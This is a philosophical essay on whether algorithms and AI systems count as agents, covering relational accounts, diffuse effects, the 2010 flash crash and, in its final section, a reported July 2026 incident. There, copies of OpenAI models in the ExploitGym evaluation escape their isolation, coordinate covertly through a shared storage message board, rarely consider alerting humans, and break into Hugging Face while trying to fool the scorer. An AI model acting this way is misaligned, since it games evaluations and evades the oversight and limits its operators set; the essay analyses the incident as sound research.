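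This is a good description of a loan officer who approves whatever the credit score recommends. But it seems too broad as a definition of an agent, because a storm that ruins a wedding also has an impact on everyone's plans. The definition also fits diffuse effects poorly, because it counts something as an agent when people perceive it as one through the impacts they experience. LinkedIn's members would hardly notice the extra seconds that its new ranker took up, so a ranker could change a great deal in total without clearly counting as an agent for any of the people it affects.

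### Agency as something people ascribe

Timaite and Castelle also think that agency depends on how others treat a thing, but they require more than impact. They draw on the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions:

- **Flexibility:** controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react.
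- **Accountability:** being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act, with reasons to give in each case.

Timaite and Castelle use these dimensions to compare six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six include control and composition. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any element of accountability, in the form of an obligation to return favours. They therefore think most AI researchers have left out something essential. In their view, people ascribe agency to one another when they hold one another to account, so it makes no sense to say that AI models have more of it every year. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and they criticise Chan and colleagues, among others, for writing about "increasingly agentic" systems. They also suspect that such talk helps companies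 avoid blame.

They cite an experiment in which only some of the people who had used a chatbot attributed agency to it afterwards. They also mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. Revoking permission changed the cars' standing, though presumably not how well they drove.

The experiment shows that people disagree about a chatbot's agency, but some of them may be wrong, as in disagreements about whether fish feel pain. The claim that agency can't come in degrees is hard to reconcile with the framework itself, because a system can be better or worse at anticipating reactions. Chan and colleagues' characteristics, such as long-term planning, mostly concern flexibility. Both sides could accept that AI systems may well be gaining flexibility without gaining accountability.

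### Large models as social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) proposes comparing large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies instead of picturing them as agents. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that modifies how culture passes from mind to mind. A social technology reorganises relationships among people, often on a very large scale.

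A market price, for instance, condenses a great many facts about production into one figure, which buyers can act on without knowing those facts. A large model does something similar with text and images. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing through the software with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

Compression loses information, and the loss can favour one group over another. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with worse until the mixture only just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked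 purely technical.

Feeds also rely on compressed summaries of users and posts. If Instagram's formula counts a friendly comment and a furious one equally, the score doesn't reflect the difference between them. One can ask who benefits from ignoring that difference, without deciding whether the ranking system is an agent.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes further and calls it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That seems too strong, because bureaucracies are included among the social technologies, and List argues that some organisations with bureaucracies are agents. Being a social technology therefore doesn't rule out being an agent.

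Farrell and colleagues make a better argument by comparing capacities. They say that humans and other animals act on a changing world, revise their models of it and devise new goals, whereas large models "simply sample and generate text and images". This argument is persuasive for a model that answers a single question, but less so for newer products that carry out long tasks.

### Co-agency and networks of care

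*What, if not agency?* (Demski, 2025) explains the researcher Sahil's ideas about what people should build instead of agents. AI developers usually aim for something that will thrive almost anywhere they put it. Sahil would aim for *co-agency*, something in which almost any *person* would thrive. Demski compares an agent to a robot superhero and co-agency to a robotic suit that turns its wearer into a superhero. One example is "soloware", software that someone makes for her own use with an AI's help. She might use it to read her feeds without the features that platforms add to hold her attention.

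Sahil also thinks about protection without dividing the world into agents. If someone has an infection, her immune system responds first. If that isn't enough, she may treat it herself, then her family may help, then doctors, who are supported by medical research and national health programmes. Sahil calls this a *network of care*. One can assess it knowing only which problems it can deal with. He describes the dangers of AI as *indifference risks*, in which a powerful system, or a person using one, doesn't respond to the concerns that the network protects.

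This idea helps to explain why diffuse effects are hard to correct, although Demski doesn't apply it to them. A network of care usually responds when some part of it detects a problem. A tenant whose rent goes up by 2% might complain to her landlord, but a city council couldn't learn from her complaint about one flat that rents are rising everywhere.

Sahil's plan assumes a period when AI systems are very capable but not good at protecting themselves. He expects such a period because he thinks self-preservation requires a close connection with one's own body. A perfect computer simulation of a person would try to keep its simulated body at the right temperature but ignore the temperature of the processor. He compares such systems to people who can't feel pain, who he says know they should take care of themselves but lack the motivation.

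Demski says he may be more sceptical of this than of any other part. He thinks a simulated person could learn what its situation was with only a little extra work, and he sees no reason why AI systems should take especially long to develop effective self-preservation. He also doubts the medical comparison, because people who can't feel pain may simply not know when they are injured.

In the comments, one reader objected that an AI system could be poorly connected to its own hardware and still pursue its goals ruthlessly. Another worried that if everyone used custom software, the causes of anything would be harder to trace. That would be a serious problem for attributing diffuse effects, because a thousand homemade ranking systems would have no common formula to inspect.

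### Do relational accounts explain anything?

The case for locating agency in relations between people and systems depends on identifying a relation that makes a difference. Suppose arguments make up 10% of a feed. That share stays the same if the ranker gives comments more weight but the audience is placid, or if the audience becomes more quarrelsome but the weight stays the same. If both change, the share rises to 30%. The increase then comes from the combination, and researchers who varied only the ranker or only the audience would miss it.

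Bennett's account of reactive power explains in a similar way, by tracing how a change in the law helped to cause a shortage. The claim that "the assemblage caused the blackout" explains little until someone says which connections mattered, and one can describe them without the word "agency". The relational accounts are therefore more useful as advice about where to look than as explanations.

Treating people and things alike also helps at the start of an investigation, since someone who considered only people might never think of reactive power. It helps less at the end because, as Brey points out, we can argue with people but can only build, redesign or remove a speed bump. Some AI agents can follow a new rule given in plain words, so people may no longer be the only ones we can persuade. The difference between what we can persuade and what we can only rebuild still matters to anyone trying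 to prevent a harm, and calling everything an actant obscures it.

The accounts disagree most about when a system would become an agent. In Latour's theory there is no such moment, because even a speed bump is already an actant. On the impact account, a system becomes an agent whenever people start to rely on it, and it can stop being one the next day. Farrell and colleagues say that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from acquiring the capacities of an agent. Brey thinks some machines might be capable of moral deliberation, and that people might expect them to behave morally. But he doubts that they could be fully responsible without free will or the capacity for pleasure and pain, so he would call them "quasi-moral agents".

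Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would praise or blame the system, whether they would consider it answerable for what it does, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one in return. In 2025 they thought these questions might well sound absurd, partly because models didn't keep learning, so blaming them would achieve nothing. They also argue that researchers who test models for deception already treat them as accountable, so on their theory the models are agents for those researchers, though not for everyone.

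That position is consistent, but it makes agency a poor guide to what a system will do. A regulator deciding whether to license a self-driving car needs to know how well it anticipates pedestrians, and needs to know this before anyone has begun to hold the car to account.

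## Describing effects by time, scale, speed and adaptability

One could study feeds, credit scores, trading programs and self-driving cars without deciding whether they are agents or looking for who or what acted. One would instead describe four variables: how long the effects last, at what scale they occur, how fast the system works compared with the people who might correct it, and how adaptable it is.

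Describing effects this way suits diffuse effects, which have no obvious author. A consumer group can count the applicants wrongly refused when a bank uses a credit model, and estimate how many more there will be by next month, before anyone has settled whether the model, the bank or the credit industry refused them.

### Medial efficacy

In *Algorithms and Medial Efficacy*, Lushetich (2020) argues that critics of algorithms too often trace what goes wrong to a single origin, usually the programmer's intention. When Google's software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, for example, one could point out that most of Google's programmers were white. She thinks this point has some merit, but doubts that intention, or even unconscious bias, is the right category for a process that keeps repeating generalisations from limited data.

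She instead proposes *medial efficacy*, the power of a medium to change things by how it arranges time, space, objects and actions, regardless of anyone's intentions. She treats a medium as both a setting and a practice, so a trading system is as much a medium as radio is.

The idea comes partly from the study of ritual. Christian communion works through its content, the teaching about what the bread is and what it does for the congregation. A ritual can also work through its form. When people repeat the same actions in the same order in front of witnesses, the arrangement starts to look like the way things are, and this can change how onlookers see the world even if nobody intended it. Credit scores may work like this too, although the example isn't Lushetich's. A lender who sees a three-digit number at the top of every application may come to think of creditworthiness as a single quantity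 that each person has.

Lushetich also draws on two media theorists. Cornelia Vismann wrote that a plough drawing a line in the ground produces the person who then claims to be master of both the plough and the ploughing. She thought tools have an *Eigenpraxis*, roughly a practice of their own, which steers what people do with them. Marshall McLuhan thought that radio produces a kind of totalitarianism by merging the space people listen in with the space they live in, regardless of what anyone broadcasts.

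The main example in Lushetich's essay, published in The Philosophical Salon, is high-frequency trading, in which programs place and cancel orders far faster than people can. Fast programs distort market information, slower programs at large institutions react to the distortion, and new prices result. Someone programmed the instruction to place and cancel the same order 10,000 times a second, but Lushetich argues that nobody programmed the ratio between the fast and slow programs, the distortions that repetition causes, or what the programs learn. She writes that the effects become impossible to predict after 100 million repetitions.

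That last claim is too strong. At 10,000 repetitions a second, a program reaches 100 million in under three hours, yet markets don't become unpredictable after three hours of trading each day. Repetition can even make things easier to predict. In 100 million throws of a fair die, the share of sixes will be extremely close to one in six. Repeated trades are hard to predict less because of their number than because other traders respond to them, and those responses change the conditions for the next trade.

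The essay ends with the question of how relationships of scale, velocity and adaptability create new realities, and with a call to think in diffuse categories instead of single entities. It doesn't answer the question or explain how to measure any of these things, and it discusses time only as part of what a medium arranges. The other writers below each cover some of the four variables, so a full account requires combining several works.

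### Counting wrong refusals

An illustration with invented figures shows how the variables fit together. Suppose an automated lender makes a million decisions a day and wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000. People take 30 days to notice the fault and put it right. If $N$ is the number of decisions a day, $e$ the error rate and $T$ the correction time in days, the number of wrong refusals is

$$W = N e T = 1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 30 = 3{,}000$$

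An office whose staff make 1,000 decisions a day, with the same error rate and correction time as the automated lender, would wrongly refuse only 3 people, because it handles fewer applicants.

Now suppose the lender retrains its model every ten days and the error rate doubles each time. Something like this could happen if the lender learns only from the loans it has made. The people it wrongly refused never get the chance to repay, so its data don't show the mistake. The lender then wrongly refuses 100 people a day for ten days, 200 a day for the next ten and 400 a day for the last ten, which makes 7,000 in total. More generally, if the error rate is multiplied by $g$ every $d$ days, and the correction comes after $n$ such periods, the total is

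$$W = N e d\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{n-1})$$

In this example, $N$ represents scale and $T$ is correction time. Speed is how often the lender retrains, and adaptability is how much each retraining changes the error rate. The table shows the effect of halving each one.

| Change | Wrong refusals if the error rate is fixed | Wrong refusals if retraining raises it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 7,000 |
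| Scale: 500,000 decisions a day | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Correction time: 15 days | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Speed: retraining every 20 days | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Adaptability: each retraining raises the error rate by 50%, not 100% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

If the error rate is fixed, halving the scale prevents as many wrong refusals as halving the correction time. If the error rate keeps rising, halving the correction time prevents many more, because the last 15 days account for 5,000 of the 7,000 wrong refusals.

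Adaptability can also help. If each retraining halved the error rate, the total would be 1,750, compared with 3,000 for a model that never changes. So one has to know whether a system is getting better or worse by the standard one cares about, not just that it adapts.

The total leaves out some things that matter to applicants. A thousand offices each making 1,000 decisions a day would also wrongly refuse 3,000 people a day. But different offices would probably make different mistakes, so someone refused by one could try another. A single model tends to repeat the same mistake with the same sort of person, but correcting it once helps everyone, while the offices might each need a separate correction. The total also gives a wrongly refused store card the same weight as a wrongly refused mortgage.

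### Judging too soon and too often

The calculation assumes that the error rate does not depend on how long each decision takes. Susser (2022) argues in *Decision Time* that automated judgements can go wrong because they are quick. He distinguishes four aspects of speed but does not claim that the list is complete.

*Duration* is how long it takes to reach a judgement. The events being judged often take time to unfold too. Someone might post a message threatening to kill a friend, and later posts might show that the friend had just lured him to his own surprise party. A filter that judges the first message immediately can't take the later ones into account because they don't exist yet. Better language understanding or more computing power wouldn't change that.

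*Timing* is when the judgement comes relative to the conduct. A platform can remove an abusive post after people have seen it, or block it after the user clicks "post" but before anyone else sees it. Banks similarly use fast algorithms to stop suspicious payments before they go through. Susser worries that prevention will become the default just because it is possible. He cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who argued that perfect enforcement of a badly written rule locks in its mistakes.

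*Frequency* is how often judgements happen. Susser thinks frequent checks are, in one respect, fairly harmless when they test whether someone broke a rule. An ankle monitor that checks its location more often just raises the alarm sooner. Credit scores are different because they are supposed to sum up conduct over a long period. Borrowers could once expect a new score about every month, but credit bureaus now adjust scores constantly, so each slip counts immediately and people have less time to make up for it.

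Frequent scoring, however, also lets corrections take effect sooner. If a bank wrongly records a missed payment and corrects the record the next day, a constantly updated score can recover that same day, whereas a monthly score might stay wrong for weeks. Errors take effect sooner too, and which matters more probably depends on how long it takes someone to spot the error.

*Lived time* is how people experience all this. Susser speculates that people need time to understand a decision before they can learn from it or contest it. If so, a system's speed can lengthen its correction time, because the people best placed to notice a mistake don't know that a decision has been made about them.

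Susser also points out that faster decisions can shift work elsewhere instead of removing it. Social media companies automated much of their moderation, then had to build slow appeals processes to handle the errors. Suppose automation saves five minutes per decision, but each wrong decision later takes ten hours to sort out. Automation saves time overall only if fewer than one decision in 120 is wrong. The automated lender above would easily stay below that error rate, but a poor content filter might not. Even when automation saves time overall, the lender may save the five minutes while the applicant spends the ten hours.

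Some people also get more time than others. Facebook routed complaints about politicians and celebrities to better-trained staff for extra review, while ordinary users got quick decisions. US car lenders have used devices, mainly on borrowers with poor credit, that disable a car as soon as the borrower misses a payment. Two groups could therefore wait the same average time for a correction, while one of them is without its cars.

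### Power at the scale of a law

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) focuses more on how scale and speed affect power, by which Lazar roughly means the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. It discusses *algorithmic intermediaries*, systems through which people deal with one another, such as feeds, search engines and online marketplaces.

Go-betweens have always had power. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, watches the people around him, learns what they believe and adapts what he tells each of them. But he can influence only a few people at a time. Laws and languages shape millions of lives, but they usually change slowly, and nobody can adjust them for each person from moment to moment.

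Lazar argues that the speed and scale of algorithmic intermediaries let them combine the reach of a law with the adaptability of a go-between. One person can also change them. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts, which changed the conversations of so many people faster than any legislator could have.

Lazar's account also suggests that the refusals calculation is too simple for platforms. A lender's errors grow in proportion to the number of applicants, but a platform connects its users, and Lazar thinks that many online harms, perhaps most, come from what users do to one another through it. A thousand users form 499,500 possible pairs and 2,000 form 1,999,000, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the possible pairs. Most pairs never meet, so the harm needn't quadruple, but there is no reason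 to expect it only to double.

He argues that over longer periods these systems reshape markets, friendships and public debate. He thinks this happens much faster than with earlier technologies, because companies can deploy a new system to billions of people at once. Generative AI, for example, upset familiar ways of assessing students almost overnight.

But a system can reach everyone at once and still take years to change what they do. Lazar says that a system's effects are often unintended and depend on how people resist it or adapt it to their own purposes. A platform can change its formula in an afternoon, while the people who post on it take months to learn what now does well. So it helps to distinguish the speed of a system from the speed of its effects.

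### Snapshots of a changing world

Both the calculation and Susser's first three aspects treat time as something a clock measures. The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought clock time left out what he called duration, the continuous flow of change as people experience it. Susser uses "duration" to mean the length of a decision, which is almost the opposite idea. Bergson's work also influenced process philosophy, which holds that processes are more fundamental than things.

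On a process view, an AI system is a continuing process in which people collect data, train models, act on the results and collect more data. A hiring model that learns from past interviews applies earlier managers' preferences to applicants those managers never met. If police patrol wherever a model predicts crime, their patrols change the records the model uses for its next predictions.

This makes correction harder than the calculation suggested. A fault may have entered the data years before the first wrong refusal. If the lender repairs its current model but later retrains on the same records, the fault can come back. A process view doesn't establish how long the repair will take, but it gives the lender a reason to look further back than the last update.

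Bergson can also support the view that algorithms have agency. In *Pour une apologie critique de l'agentivité algorithmique* (roughly, "for a critical defence of algorithmic agency"), Jaton and Lenglet want to reconcile computer scientists with the social scientists who criticise them. They define algorithmic agency as the capacity of complex programs to make a difference within a collective, which is close to the weakest sense of "agency". Their more interesting claim is that this agency involves a kind of intelligence.

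To build an algorithm, engineers assemble a reference dataset that pairs inputs with the right outputs, such as photographs with rectangles drawn around the faces. The algorithm approximates the relation between the two. In the simplest case, a standard method draws the best straight line through points on a graph, and the result is two numbers, the line's slope and its height where it crosses the vertical axis.

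Jaton and Lenglet see two of Bergson's marks of intelligence in this method. One is concentration, because the method ignores the rest of the world and reduces its error on those points. The other is relating new things to old ones, because the line assigns a value to any new point. They argue that algorithms lack intuition, Bergson's name for a direct grasp of duration. Algorithms depend on categories that people set in advance, so they do badly with what is fluid or undefined. For example, a face recognition algorithm may fail on a distorted image or in strange lighting.

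"Concentration" seems too strong a word for a method that couldn't attend to anything else. The paper acknowledges that the method involves no will, and that the effort is there only because of how the method is built. The paper's examples of failure also don't clearly show a lack of intuition, since engineers can often fix a lighting problem by adding darker photographs to the dataset.

Their limit makes more sense in terms of speed. Bergson compared ordinary thinking to a film camera, which takes still pictures and makes movement out of them. A feed ranker that retrains every day similarly works from daily snapshots of its users. If tastes drift over months, the snapshots are recent enough. If a harmless phrase becomes an insult in one afternoon, yesterday's model will still treat it as harmless. Someone counting a ranker's mistakes mainly needs to know whether the latest snapshot is recent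 enough, though Bergson may be right that no number of stills adds up to movement as we experience it.

### A crash in minutes and a drift over a year

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies' shares fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the "flash crash", as it became known, and published their conclusions in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

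Mother Jones (2010) quoted the report's account of how the crash began. Investors were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program fed its orders into the market within 20 minutes.

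The rule made the program's selling speed depend on the market's trading volume. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts a minute, it would sell 900 a minute and take about 83 minutes to finish. At 42,000 a minute, it would sell 3,780 a minute and finish in about 20 minutes. The rule in effect treats heavy trading as a sign that the market can absorb more sales. But trading can also be heavy because anxious traders are quickly passing the same contracts to one another, and then the program sells faster even though there are few real buyers.

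The program wasn't adaptable in the sense used here. It responded to trading volume, but its rule stayed at 9%. A system can therefore take part in a very fast and widespread disruption without learning anything. Chilton says the trouble spread when traders who profit from price differences between markets moved to other venues, so the reach of the crash also depended on the connections between markets.

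CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, disputed the emphasis on this one seller. It noted that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. Both figures may be right, but the second is more relevant to a crash that lasted minutes. The first makes the program look about seven times smaller because it divides by the whole day's trading. Even 9% may understate the program's influence, because the program only sold, while many other traders both bought and sold.

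People noticed the crash at once because prices were on every trader's screen. CME Group says its automatic safeguards worked as designed, including "stop logic", which briefly halts trading when waiting orders would move the price too far. Explaining the crash took much longer. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and the final report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

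A feed ranker can produce the opposite pattern. It orders posts in a fraction of a second, but its effect on what people see may build up over a year. Suppose arguments make up 10% of a feed and their share grows by 0.2% of its current value each day. The share is 10.02% after one day and still less than 10.3% after two weeks, when a user who had kept count would hardly see a difference. After a year it is more than 20%.

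Engineers could probably change the weights within hours, as Instagram's engineers can, but noticing the problem could take a year, and by then people who post may have learnt to pick fights. The correction time in the calculation is therefore the sum of several delays, and which one is longest varies from case to case. Halting trading automatically is a good remedy for a fall that everyone can see, but an automatic halt would not stop a feed from drifting by at most 0.2% a day unless someone compared today's feed with last year's.

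### Do the variables explain, or only describe?

A lender's speed and its reach of a million people a day don't explain why it refused the wrong applicants. To understand those mistakes, one has to know that the lender learns nothing about the people it turns away. Similarly, the 9% rule explains more about the flash crash than speed does.

A defender of the four variables can reply that they answer some "what if?" questions. For example, if people had corrected the lender in 15 days, it would have wrongly refused 2,000 applicants instead of 7,000. This is a causal claim that could be false, for instance if the error rate doesn't really double. The reply works for the size of an effect but not for where the effect came from, so the variables need an accompanying account of the mechanism.

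The variables also fit things unrelated to algorithms. A storm has a duration, an extent and a speed. An influenza outbreak has all three, and the virus changes as it spreads. If the account describes feeds and influenza equally well, it may seem to miss whatever is special about feeds.

For some purposes that is an advantage. Health officials have good reason to care about doubling times and response delays, and the same arithmetic shows why correcting the lender early matters so much. But the options for changing the outcome differ in each case. Managers chose the metrics a ranker is optimized for and can choose others, while nobody chose what makes an influenza virus spread. The four variables don't record this difference, and a description that uses only them may also leave no one to hold responsible.

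### What has the speed, and what adapts?

One can't measure a system's speed without deciding what belongs to it, which makes it hard to avoid thinking in single entities, as Lushetich hopes to do. The speed of the feed could mean milliseconds per post, a day per retraining or a year per change of metrics, depending on what counts as the feed. The speed of the 2010 selling program is even harder to measure, because it depended on how much everyone else was trading.

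One way around this is to measure the effect instead of the system. A city could count the loans wrongly refused each day across all its lenders, without deciding how many systems produced the refusals. This works if the aim is to find out how large the problem is. Anyone who then wants to halve the error rate has to change something in particular, and so has to draw a boundary around it, though what is inside the boundary need not be an agent.

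Adaptability is a more serious problem, since Floridi and Sanders make it one of their criteria of agency. Lazar similarly calls the ability of these systems to detect changes and act on them "the *agential* dimension of computing", and he calls algorithmic intermediaries "discrete actors". He means agency in a functional sense, which doesn't depend on any inner qualities. He also thinks that some AI systems exercise power *themselves*, when their decisions affect people in ways that designers and operators can't foresee or control, though he denies that this makes them morally responsible.

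Lushetich also keeps the concept of agency. In her first essay, she describes *Eigenpraxis* as the way an "agent-thing" steers events in new directions. In *What Is Bio-Medial-Politics?*, she adds that machines interact with each other on timescales beyond human ones, and recommends tactics based on a "distributed agency" that includes machines. She seems to object less to agency itself than to locating it in one programmer or one program.

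A defender of the four variables could say that adaptability alone doesn't make something an agent. An influenza virus adapts, but most people wouldn't say it has a goal. In the refusals calculation, $g$ is only the factor by which the error rate changes at each retraining, and one could estimate it from past records without mentioning goals. This seems right, so one can use the variables without calling the lender an agent.

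Prediction is harder without past records. Suppose the lender has just changed its system and nobody has yet seen it retrain. Time, scale, speed and adaptability aren't enough to predict whether the error rate will double, halve or stay the same. Someone who knows that the system aims to reduce defaults, and that it gets no data on whether the people it refused would have repaid, has a reason to expect more wrong refusals. That prediction relies on the system's aim and the information available to it, which is how people usually predict what agents will do.

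## Does the agent description predict better? The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Knowing a system's goal should help most in predicting its behavior when something blocks its way. Suppose a program downloads a file from the same address every morning, and one day the address stops working. If the program only follows a script, it will try the address again or stop. If it is pursuing the file, it will look for another copy. Calling a system an agent is worthwhile if it leads to predictions like this one that come true more often than those of a simpler description.

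A program that tries things at random will also find another route eventually, so finding one doesn't show that a system has a goal. Attributing a goal to the system also predicts what it will leave alone. It should drop a route that no longer leads to the goal, and it shouldn't take detours while the direct route is open. Kenton and colleagues' causal test relies on a similar idea. The observer also has to name the goal beforehand, because it's possible to find a goal that fits almost any behaviour afterwards.

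### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of copies of its models at once and intended each to work alone, without the internet. OpenAI's technical report says that some copies got around both restrictions, used a shared storage service as a message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

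OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 copies used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these copies joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model and 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI calls each running copy an agent, but the word "copy" leaves open how many agents there were.

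Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt by the copies to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many copies already had a general method for working out the flag, but they had concluded from the paper that describes ExploitGym that the scorer would check *how* they got it. Early reports had suggested that the copies wanted the answers to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets.

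The investigators had an AI system classify the recorded reasoning of 100 copies that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 showed an interest in solutions or other copies' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these results carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

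The copies were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they got the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it.

### What the goal predicted

Someone who knew only that the copies wanted a high score would expect a copy with the right flag to submit it. Someone who also knew what the copies believed would make a better prediction. A copy that wants to pass but expects the scorer to reject its flag will look for a way to fool the scorer, and many copies did this for days. This is a good case for Dennett's intentional stance, because the copies' false belief that the scorer would reject the right flag explains behavior that a correct description of the scorer can't.

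The message board is a rough test of what happens when someone blocks a route. Copies had been leaving each other messages in the storage service since May. In early July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon copies were exchanging messages again by a different method.

But training could also explain this. OpenAI found that copies had sometimes communicated without permission while it was training the research model, and that the training had reinforced this. The copies could therefore have created the new board out of a habit of looking for other copies. A habit should appear on easy and hard tasks alike, whereas a copy pursuing a pass mark has more reason to seek help when it is stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these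 made up 93% of the tasks that copies discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

That supports the goal explanation, though not conclusively. OpenAI also found that copies that reasoned more were more likely to use the board, and a copy that is stuck tends to reason for longer. Even a copy that explored at random would find the board more often if it had more time. Separating the two effects would require comparing copies that did the same amount of reasoning on solved and unsolved tasks.

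There is weaker evidence that copies dropped routes that led nowhere. One of the main coordinators asked other copies to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in its own test. They found none, and the coordinator then seems to have stopped pursuing the attack. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have used up its computing budget.

All these explanations came after the event. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong before joining the investigation, including the number of copies, what they wanted from Hugging Face and how willing they were to take risks for one another. Thinking of the copies as agents was not enough to predict these things, because one also needs to know the goal and whose goal it is.

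### How many agents were there?

One answer is that there was essentially a single agent, the research model, running many times. This explains why the copies were so alike. They often understood each other's terse messages immediately. One copy set up a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another seems to have had the same idea independently. Among 1,200 people, somebody would probably have told a manager, but Wijk and colleagues found only three to six copies that considered alerting humans, and none that did.

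Treating the model as a single agent doesn't explain why some copies used the board and others didn't, or why copies interfered with each other's work. After one copy accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove which of them had written each one, which a single agent would have no need to do.

Counting each copy as an agent explains these differences better, because the copies had different tasks and budgets and had read different messages. One copy proposed a way for other copies to send back information about the scorer after finishing. Several tried it, at some risk to their own tasks. When the copy that proposed it was about to finish, it judged the risk to its own task too high and abandoned its attempt.

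Another copy judged the attack malicious and took no part. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for its name so that people could honour it. But it's unclear whether the refusal reflects anything lasting about that copy. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the copy might decide differently if it were restarted from just before its decision. If it refused nearly every time in a thousand restarts, something in its situation or earlier reasoning would explain the refusal. If it refused only twice, it would be more accurate to say that the model occasionally refuses.

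The copies' sacrifices are hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own pass mark. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, and several runs did end early. Many of the volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances of passing, because the scorer would see that they had found the flag by an illegitimate method. They therefore had little to lose by volunteering, but that doesn't explain why they chose to help.

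These experiments make more sense if the group was the agent, since an experiment that made one copy fail its task could produce a result that helped hundreds of others. Group agency also requires a procedure for reaching joint judgements and acting on them, and the group had something like one. Coordinators assigned work, and copies could veto a plan or ask others to wait. One copy asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

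The group could also change course quickly. Of 533 copies that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. Anyone trying to predict what one of these copies would do that day would have learned more from the board than from the copy's task.

But the procedure often failed. One copy gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Some copies ignored requests to pause, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Early on 12 July many copies, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once, and the attack dwindled. A company would normally have replaced the coordinators, though the copies had also found little to help them fool the scorer.

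Some of the apparent teamwork may also be an artefact of the investigation. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the copies coordinated.

The largest candidate is OpenAI's whole testing operation, including its staff. This explains why so many copies were running and why nobody stopped them. In late May an internal team saw a copy using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI may well be a group agent, but on this account it caused the attack without deciding on it, because what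 some of its staff knew didn't reach the people who could have acted.

### The case against starting with the model

Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* argues that people should first ask which human decisions optimised the model to behave like this, rather than begin with the model itself. The essay objects that headlines saying OpenAI's models "went rogue" leave out the people who trained a model to find security flaws, removed its safeguards and tested it on a machine with a live network connection. It argues that including those people in the system makes the attack look more like incompetence than science fiction. The essay also blames the conditions in which they worked, since even a competent OpenAI would belong to an industry that must constantly escalate.

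Much of the evidence supports this. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. In tests after the attack, it found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded copies for getting around restrictions.

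Humans also chose the scoring rule. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They found that a copy got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating, so there was no extra penalty for trying to cheat.

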